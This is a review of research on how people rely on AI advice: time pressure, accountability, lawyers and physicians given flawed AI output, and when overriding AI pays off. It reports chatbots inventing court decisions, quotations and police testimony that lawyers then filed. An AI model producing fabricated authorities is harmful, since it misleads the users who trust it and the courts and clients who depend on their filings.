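People in this experiment rated their confidence after every answer, before seeing any feedback. They were more confident when AI was available (82.2% compared with 77.5% without it), and about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. They were still more likely to be right when they felt more confident.

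### How far advice moves an estimate

The answer to a reasoning problem is either right or wrong, but people often use AI to estimate a quantity, and then they can accept part of its advice. Researchers measure this with the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

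Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. An AI estimates 50%, and she settles on 40%. Her weight of advice is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 30%, 1 if she had moved to 50%, and −0.25 if she had moved away from the AI's estimate to 25%. The formula is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

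In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this idea to study 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with an AI's estimates. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was a real system that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

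The experts' estimates were more accurate on average with AI. Without it, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points with no time limit and 15.3 with the countdown. With AI, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points. The experts also relied on the AI slightly more with the countdown, averaging 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 without it. This difference was statistically reliable. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

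The researchers also counted wrong reversals, in which an expert had been right alone but changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. They treated an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. The experts made 19 wrong reversals in 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it, or about 7% each time. But these mistaken estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

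That increase in severity is only suggestive. Rosbach and colleagues did not test it statistically, and with 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, a difference of about 8 points could easily arise by chance. The equal number of reversals is also weak evidence that time pressure doesn't affect how often they happen, because there were so few.

Even the rise in reliance has another possible explanation. To keep every score between 0 and 1, the researchers used a version of the formula that ignores the direction of change:

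reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The pathologist who goes from 30% to 40% still scores 0.5. But if she ignores the AI and happens to say 25% the second time, she scores 5 / (25 + 5), or about 0.17. People rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart, so some of what this formula counts as reliance is inconsistency. If hurried estimates vary more, the score could rise even when the AI has no more influence than it does without time pressure.

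A separate analysis makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Rosbach and colleagues estimated how much each expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate contributed to the final one, taking direction into account. With the countdown, the AI's contribution rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while that of the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The experts still gave slightly more weight to their own judgment under time pressure.

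### When advice appears automatically

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect when people saw the AI's answer before giving their own. In a fictional task, people chose medicines for sick aliens by applying rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It gave a short explanation that people could check against the rules.

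In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed. Overreliance here means choosing the AI's medicine when it was wrong or inferior.

| When the AI's advice appeared | Overreliance without timer | Overreliance with timer | Time per alien without timer | Time per alien with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
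| With the problem | 41% | 59% | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

Time pressure reliably increased overreliance only when the AI's advice appeared with the problem. These people did not become much less accurate overall, because following the AI also helped them avoid many of their own mistakes. On a scale where the best medicine earned 1 point and an inferior one earned half a point, their average fell from 0.77 to 0.74 under time pressure, while the average for people without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

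An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no reliable increase in reliance on the AI under time pressure when advice appeared first (51% without time pressure and 56% with it). Each person alternated between blocks with and without timers, and many kept working quickly after the timers were removed. If hurrying carries over in this way, comparing the same person with and without a timer will underestimate the effect of time pressure. People who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, but personality questionnaires did little to predict who they would be.

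*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and people gave a first answer before seeing the decision of a simulated facial recognition system. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice improved their accuracy most when they had seen the photographs for only 2 seconds. But when the system was wrong, its advice made them less accurate at all three viewing times.

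The time limit applied to viewing the faces, not to answering, so this differs somewhat from hurrying a decision. Someone who has barely seen a face has good reason to give more weight to a system that is usually right. An earlier preregistered experiment by Hua and colleagues used easier pairs of faces and found a similar pattern that was not statistically significant. They suspect that people did so well on their own that the system could do little to help.

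Older research on automated aids also links time pressure to greater reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite Stephen Rice and colleagues' *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008) as evidence. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice more and did as well as the aid or better.

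But time pressure does not always increase reliance. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey found that people relied less on automation in time-critical situations. They also mention research on consumers' price judgments in which time pressure did not reliably change how strongly people stuck to a number they had seen first. By contrast, in a study of AI predictions about students' performance, people with less time stayed closer to the AI's prediction.

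Time pressure may also make people search less without making them trust an aid more. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants saw only a small part of each image at a time, through a window they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much they searched. On half of the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time first classified the bag as dangerous or safe.

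People given 5 seconds per bag were worse at finding weapons than people given 10. They also searched less of each bag that contained no weapon before answering. Searching less gives people less chance to catch an aid's mistakes, but a deadline shortens searches even without an aid. Researchers who measure only how much people search could therefore mistake haste for reliance on the aid.

### When people have to ask

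Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people matching missiles to missions in a simulated planning task. Participants could ask an automated aid for help, as people usually have to do with a chatbot. They asked more often when time was short, but they did not reliably change their overall strategy.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, studied much longer deadlines. They gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a small web application, with any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded each developer's work and divided it into steps. They then used a language model to estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The *offloading score* is the share of those steps that AI saved:

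offloading score = (steps without AI − actual steps) / steps without AI

For example, a developer who took 110 steps to do what would have taken 200 without AI would score 90 / 200, or 0.45. The average was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit. Developers with one hour also used the AI's output with little or no change more often (25.6% of interactions compared with 11.9%) and rejected it less often (15.6% compared with 22.8%).

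The groups did not reliably differ in the number of requests to the AI, the share of time spent using it or the share of code it had written. More importantly, Padmakumar and colleagues ran the study to validate their score. They assumed that time pressure increases reliance and took the higher score in the one-hour group as a sign that the score worked, so the same result can't provide strong independent evidence for the assumption. The estimates of work without AI also came from a language model, and errors in them would affect the score.

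### Workload without a deadline

A person can also be overloaded without a deadline, as when a nurse watches several patients or a driver follows directions while talking. Extra work could make people rely on AI more because they have less attention to spare. But if they can slow down, they may still check its answers. The Chilean students who judged headlines while remembering a number took slightly longer but remained about as accurate.

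*Offloading under cognitive load* reports that people were willing to hand part of a demanding attention task to an algorithm. In a later study, *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, people were more willing to hand over the tracking of moving objects when they also had a second task, which involved mentally rotating shapes.

These studies fit the idea that people use algorithms to manage their workload, but they provide little evidence about whether busy people believe wrong answers, because deciding to let an algorithm do a task is different from accepting an answer after reading it. People in the second study did the two tasks on different trials, so they did not have to divide their attention between them. They may have handed over the tracking to avoid boredom or switching between tasks. The tasks also had low stakes, unlike decisions in a busy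 hospital.

Rosbach and colleagues report that research has mainly linked automation bias to multitasking, but that it also occurs when people have only one task. One possible reason is that checking an automated answer can be difficult. People may accept a wrong answer because they are too busy to check it, or because they don't know how to check it even when they have nothing else to do. Researchers would need to vary workload and the difficulty of checking separately to tell these causes apart.

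### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in how people received advice and in how much time the deadline left them to use it.

| Study | How people got advice | Time pressure | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Asked a chatbot if they wished | 30 seconds per problem | No reliable increase |
| Swaroop and colleagues, main experiment | Saw it with the problem | Timer recommending 60 seconds | Increase |
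| Swaroop and colleagues, main experiment | Saw it after a first answer | Timer recommending 60 seconds, then 20 more | No reliable increase |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Saw it with the image | 10 seconds per image | Small increase |
| Hua and colleagues | Saw it after a first answer | 2 to 10 seconds to view faces | Increase |
| Boussemart and colleagues | Called on an aid if they wished | Less time late in the task | More requests |
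| Padmakumar and colleagues | Asked AI tools if they wished | 1 hour instead of 4 | Increase on a new measure |

A deadline could make a person rely on AI more or less, depending on how short it is. Suppose someone needs 20 seconds to type a question to a chatbot and read its reply, and another 20 seconds to check the reply. With no deadline, she can do both. With 30 seconds, she has time to ask but not to check, so she relies on the AI more. With 15 seconds, she doesn't have time to use the chatbot and has to go with her own first thought.

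If the answer is already on the screen, someone may need only two seconds to read it, so a 15-second deadline leaves enough time to copy the answer but not to check it. This could explain why time pressure increased reliance on advice shown with the problem, but didn't increase use of a chatbot when people had only 30 seconds to type a question, read the reply and enter an answer. Developers with an hour still had plenty of time to ask for help. None of these studies compared displayed and requested advice under the same deadlines, so this explanation is untested.

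The effect of time pressure may also depend on whether people see the AI's answer before giving their own. Changing an answer takes time, so people in a hurry may stick with the first one they have, which will often be the AI's if they saw it first and their own if they had already answered. Swaroop and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. Giving them less time for this last step usually made them rely on the AI less, while giving them less time before their first answer had no consistent effect. A deadline's effect can therefore depend on whether it shortens people's own thinking or their response to the advice.

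The effect of a deadline also depends on how often people catch the AI's mistakes without one. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with unlimited time already followed about three-quarters of the wrong advice they asked for, so there were few successful checks for the deadline to prevent. In Swaroop and colleagues' task, people who saw the AI's answer first and had no timer followed it only 41% of the time when it was wrong or inferior. Under time pressure, they caught fewer of its mistakes.

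## Does professional responsibility make people check AI output?

In most of the experiments on AI advice so far, people who followed a wrong answer lost a few cents at most. Pilots, lawyers and doctors have much more to lose. They can harm someone or lose their licence through a mistake, and they may have to explain it to an investigator, a judge or a patient's family. The evidence is mixed on whether this responsibility makes them check AI output carefully.

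### Students and pilots in flight simulators

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied automation bias in simulated flights and distinguished two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because an automated aid failed to report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it.

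In Skitka's experiment, reported in *Automation*, each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and pressed a button whenever certain events occurred. An automated aid announced most of these events and indicated which button to press. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges never were, so they could catch any mistake by looking at another part of the screen.

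In an experiment with 80 students, those given an aid that announced events and told them how to respond often didn't check for themselves. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

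In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether accountability would reduce these errors. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors than students who were not accountable, but accountability for other aspects of the task did not have this effect. The students seem to have put their effort into whatever they expected to be asked about. If the same is true at work, an employer who holds staff accountable for their speed shouldn't expect them to check more.

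Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two experiments that tested accountability with automated aids, the one from 2000 and Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Shah and Bliss gave 52 students a simulated combat task in which an aid helped them identify targets. The aid was right 80% of the time for some students and 60% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

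Wilkins also had 40 people play a computer game in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and got different scores, but they did not reliably differ in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone caught mistakes made by the automation.

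Wilkins's review did not include an earlier, less encouraging study of professional pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Holding some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on performance. In a later analysis of the same data, however, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance had double-checked the automation more.

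Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that, among both students and commercial pilots, those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors.

Professional pilots already answer for the safety of their flights, so the researchers' extra demand may not have made them feel much more accountable. But the link between feeling accountable and checking doesn't prove that one causes the other. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, and a pilot who has just checked everything may be readier to say that she felt accountable. It is also unclear whether the difference between the students and the pilots is due to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability, such as learning in advance that one will have to explain a judgment.

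Telling people that checking is their duty may also achieve little if nobody asks whether they did it. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, some were told that they *could* verify the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions and the second followed 3.31, not a reliable difference. A third group, who also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. But none of this training reduced omission errors.

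### Lawyers and invented cases

Since 2023, many lawyers have filed arguments based on court decisions that an AI made up, even though lawyers seem to have strong reasons to check what they file. They know beforehand that a judge will read it, they usually can't be sure what the judge thinks, and the judge expects the cases they cite to exist. The lawyers on the other side would also be glad to find a mistake.

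The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and said that their limited research subscription had made it hard to find federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

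In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. They also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. Castel punished them partly for "doubling down" instead of promptly correcting the record. Their behaviour resembles the defensive response to accountability that psychologists have found in people who have already taken a position. The lawyers had already committed themselves when the court questioned them, and they looked for support for the citations in the same place they had found them.

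The case attracted wide publicity, but the number of known cases still grew quickly. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, recalls expecting the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against making the same mistake. Around May 2025, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total in Charlotin's database at 129, from 12 countries. By 17 May 2026 it was 1,455. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software company. The database had grown by about five cases a day since 17 May.

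Courts have also imposed much larger penalties than the one in *Mata*:

- **Massachusetts:** A federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case after finding fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).
- **New York:** A federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
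- **Ontario:** A lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario. An expert called it the highest such figure in Canada (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026)).
- **New Mexico:** The state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

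Some lawyers have told courts that they had little time. In a Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with AI-generated citations. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused the errors, because lawyers facing a penalty have a reason to stress anything that might excuse them. They also don't show whether the lawyers would have checked the citations with more time.

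Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led the group responsible for AI at his firm. The firm had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The cases were real, so looking up their names would not have revealed the problem. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not punish the firm.

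Once someone had pointed out the mistake, this lawyer corrected only its most visible part. To find the rest, he would have had to read the decisions and compare them with his argument, which takes much longer than confirming that a case exists. Lawyers who use specialized software still need to do this. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which AI tools built for legal research produced false or unsupported material 17% to 33% of the time.

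Judges have made similar mistakes. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each withdrew an order that contained misquotations and other errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that someone in their chambers had used AI while drafting the order and that it had gone out before the usual review. Judges know that lawyers will read their orders closely and that a higher court may overturn them, but that knowledge didn't ensure that these two orders were reviewed in time.

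### What the count of cases can't show

The growing count doesn't prove that liability fails to make lawyers careful. Nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI and checked properly, because a correct filing gives a court no reason to mention AI. If there had been 200,000 AI-assisted filings in all, the 2,184 known cases would be about one in 90. If there had been 20 million, they would be about one in 9,000. The count can also rise while lawyers become more careful, if the number of AI-assisted filings grows faster than the share with errors falls.

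The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, because Charlotin includes a case mainly when a court has found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for these errors. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes that the database is crowd-sourced and so can't be a definitive list.

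It also includes people who aren't lawyers. Three of its five earliest entries concern people who represented themselves. They can lose their case or have to pay costs, but they have no professional licence at risk. To measure the effect of professional liability, researchers would need to compare error rates among lawyers and self-represented people who used AI for similar filings. They can't calculate either rate without knowing how many filings were correct.

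The cases show that personal liability isn't enough to make every lawyer check. One reason may be that courts usually see only the finished filing, and don't ask how a lawyer verified it until something has gone wrong. Lerner and Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they expect questions about how they reached a judgment. UNC Law Library describes a new court rule in one US state that comes closer to creating that expectation, since it requires filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". But a lawyer could sign such a statement as routinely as the filing itself.

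Lawyers are also supposed to argue for one side. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for cases that support her client gets the answer she hoped for, and people tend to be less critical of arguments whose conclusions they accept. Her opponent has a motive to look for flaws, but sees the citations only after she has filed them.

### Doctors given flawed advice

Randomized trials avoid the problem of the missing total, because researchers know how often the AI was wrong and what each participant did. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources. For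 half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the flawed advice lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and the share of first-choice diagnoses that were correct by 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

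These averages include the three cases in which the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the physicians given flawed advice correctly diagnosed about 62% of the cases where the advice was flawed, either because they rejected it or because they never looked at it.

The trial had no group without AI, so the difference combines two effects. Wrong advice may have misled some physicians, and correct advice may have helped some in the other group. The trial also didn't vary accountability. Three reviewers scored each physician's reasoning, including the evidence for and against the diagnosis, which is close to the scrutiny Lerner and Tetlock recommend. But no patient could be harmed. Physicians might check more when treating real patients, or less when their waiting room is full.

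*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 physicians with AI training each saw six cases with advice from the more recent ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgments of three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

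Both groups had the same professional duties, and the ratings gave physicians no new reason to care about their patients, only an indication of which recommendations to double-check. Some physicians who didn't see the ratings may therefore have been willing to check the recommendations but not known which ones to check.

Experts spot errors more easily, but even they miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

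When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Their profession holds all of them responsible for such readings, so responsibility alone is unlikely to explain why the experienced radiologists did better. They were probably better able to see that a suggestion didn't fit the image. The pathology experts who relied less on AI were also more experienced.

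### Does the AI take over the responsibility?

People may check less because they feel that the AI shares the responsibility. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review article, argues that language models let people "feel less personally accountable for error". A warning that the system may make mistakes leaves the user formally responsible, but she may go on relying on its answers as before.

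A chatbot may also weaken accountability by supplying reasons along with its answer. Someone who expects to justify a decision normally has to work out why she made it, and may discover that her reasons are poor. If the AI has already written a justification, she can skip that work and still feel prepared. The man with his cousin's message could have an answer ready for his sister without looking at the message again. The lawyers in *Mata* had documents from the chatbot to show the judge.

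Some of the evidence fits this account. In Skitka's first experiment, students rated how much the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks. Those who gave higher ratings made more omission errors (a correlation of about 0.44) and more commission errors (about 0.66). But they answered after the session, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than what had caused it. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds. They may have followed the aid because they trusted it, regardless of how responsible they felt.

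Skitka's experiment with 144 students also compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone, and found no reliable difference in either kind of error. Pairs might make more errors if people check less when they share responsibility, but they also have more chances to notice a mistake. These two effects may have cancelled out, or both may have been small. A human partner may also affect people's sense of responsibility differently from a machine.

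The trials with physicians don't settle the question either. The registration of Qazi and colleagues' trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists diffusion of responsibility as a possible cause of automation bias, alongside overconfidence in technology and cognitive offloading. But the trial's main results are about the physicians' accuracy, and physicians would make the same mistakes whether they felt less responsible or simply trusted the AI. The court cases are no clearer. The local counsel in Delaware accepted responsibility for the brief only after the court had found the errors, which is little evidence of how responsible he felt when he received it.

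Researchers have to vary trust and accountability separately to tell these explanations apart. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* is an experiment that does this. Participants predict demand for a product, with or without an AI tool, while the researchers vary how much reason participants have to trust the tool and how accountable participants are for its errors. The experiment began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027.

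## When is it reasonable to accept an answer without checking it?

Everyone accepts unchecked answers from timetables, calculators and pharmacists, usually with good results, although people who follow wrong advice look careless afterwards. Suppose a check takes three minutes and always finds a mistake if there is one. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, a user who checks every answer spends an average of one hour per mistake found. If it is wrong 1% of the time, she spends five hours. Five hours of checking may be worthwhile to catch a mistake in the dose of a medicine, but not in the name of an actor.

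A check is also pointless if no result would change what the person does. If the man with his cousin's message is going to fill a few bottles of water anyway, he doesn't need to check first whether the city will shut off the supply, but he does need to check before he tells his whole family. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) applies this reasoning to 74 scenarios in which an AI model can pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. The scenarios tested AI models, so they don't show how often people should check.

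In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of people who use language models, a quarter of participants described checking answers according to how serious a mistake would be. One participant was more likely to check when the stakes were high, the subject was unfamiliar, or the answer seemed illogical. The first two are good reasons to check, but the third is less dependable because a fluent wrong answer may seem logical.

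### The break-even error rate

Checking can also lower accuracy if the person is less reliable than the source. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect lies with the help of an algorithm that was right about 90% of the time. They were right 76% of the time and would have done better by always accepting the algorithm's answers.

A simple model shows when overriding an AI, or replacing its answer with one's own, does more good than harm. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*. Its user overrides a share *f* of its wrong answers and a share *a* of its right ones. If she accepted everything, her accuracy would be 1 − *p*. Overriding gains her *p* × *f* and loses her (1 − *p*) × *a*, so it raises her accuracy only if

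*p* × *f* > (1 − *p*) × *a*, that is, if *p* > *a* / (*f* + *a*).

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Overriding at these rates gives the same accuracy as accepting every answer when the chatbot's error rate is 0.073 / (0.202 + 0.073), or about 27%. People with incentives and feedback overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers and 7.8% of the right ones, which lowers this break-even rate to about 16%. The table shows how overriding at these rates would change accuracy, in percentage points, compared with accepting every answer.

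| AI's error rate | First experiment's rates | Rates with incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −7 | −7 |
| 5% | −6 | −5 |
| 20% | −2 | +2 |
| 50% | +6 | +17 |

If the AI makes 5 mistakes in 100 answers, a user who performed as people did in the first experiment would correct one of them and change about seven right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy would fall from 95% to about 89%.

These break-even rates are too low because they assume that a user who overrides a wrong answer always finds the right one. Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, people who rejected wrong advice found the right answer only about 74% of the time, which raises the first break-even rate from 27% to about 33%. With incentives and feedback, people found it about 88% of the time, which raises the break-even rate from 16% to about 17%.

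Another assumption in the model is that people would override at the same rates whatever the AI's error rate. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people who knew that an AI was nearly always right would probably override it less. But overriding less often wouldn't by itself make overriding worthwhile, because the break-even rate depends on the ratio of *f* to *a*. If the AI's error rate is 5%, overriding is worthwhile only if a user is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If it is 1%, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. In the first experiment, people were less than three times as likely.

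If the user objects to about 8 answers in 100 and one of those 8 is wrong, her objection still raises the chance of a mistake from 5% to about 13%. That may be a good reason to look the answer up, though a poor one to replace it. The model covers only people who substitute their own judgment. Someone who adds 10 cents to $1.10 and gets $1.20 has found a mistake with a check that would almost never make her reject a right answer, so all she loses by checking is a few seconds.

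### Rare errors and unequal stakes

When an AI is usually right, a method that catches fewer of its mistakes can still be more accurate overall. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of combining people with AI, using ten datasets. In the first, a person chooses, sees the AI's advice and can then switch. In the second, a person and the AI choose independently, and a second person acts as tie-breaker if they disagree. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first person, people who saw its advice rejected it 80% of the time, while tie-breakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time. But the second method was more accurate overall, because tie-breakers tended to side with the AI when it was right, while people who had already chosen seldom switched.

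People may also override an AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment on whether concern for their image leads people to reject AI advice. The treatment made people follow the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. People knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. By a rough calculation, the answers they chose instead were right only about 25% of the time, since 4.5 × (0.85 − 0.25) = 2.7. Someone who fears looking dependent on a machine may therefore check its answers to find a chance to disagree rather than to find out whether they are right.

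Overriding an AI works better when a person knows something relevant that the AI doesn't. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. They seemed better at picking out useful signals from information that the algorithm didn't have. Other judges with the same information did worse.

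Accuracy isn't always the right standard, because some mistakes matter more than others. If following a wrong answer costs *W* and rejecting a right one costs *R*, overriding pays when

*p* × *f* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *a* × *R*.

With an error rate of 5% and the first experiment's rates, *W* has to be about seven times *R*. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that she can safely take two medicines together. Wrongly accepting this could put her in hospital, whereas wrongly rejecting it would only delay one of the pills until she can ask a pharmacist. She should therefore be cautious even if the chatbot is usually right. If it tells her that her symptoms need urgent treatment, wrongly rejecting the advice is the more dangerous mistake, so she should be slow to reject it.

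### When the answer key is wrong

Estimating an AI's error rate requires a way to tell which of its answers are wrong, and experts can be mistaken about that. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which specialists had supplied along with their own solutions. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3 each.

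At first, the researchers thought that Astra had got several more wrong. When they rechecked these with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected them, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case. Someone who had sided with the experts at every disagreement would have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. It audits 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an older test written by experts. Graders had rejected the AI's answers to 98 of them. The audit attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the test itself, 4 to the grading and only 8 to the AI.

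These results favour checking again over deferring. The researchers found the experts' errors by re-examining both answers when they disagreed. If they had accepted every answer Astra gave, they would have missed its one real failure, on a problem that none of the five systems solved.

Astra's record is also weak evidence about other systems. On the same problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Each system attempted the set once under these conditions, so small differences may be due to chance, but the large ones are not. Some of the weaker systems' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert but not to other readers. Two systems, for example, used formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime in a problem about a four-dimensional one. Every problem also had a definite answer, so the set didn't test how well systems judge which problems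 are worth solving. Chandra and colleagues think current systems are still poor at this.

### How would a user notice a change?

The break-even rule is useful only to someone who roughly knows the AI's error rate, and a person who never checks is unlikely to learn it. She may also not notice if the error rate changes when a company replaces the model or when she starts asking harder questions. In some of the scenarios in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, skipping a test saved money at first but prevented learning that would have improved later decisions. A check can therefore be worthwhile even when the answer itself hardly matters.

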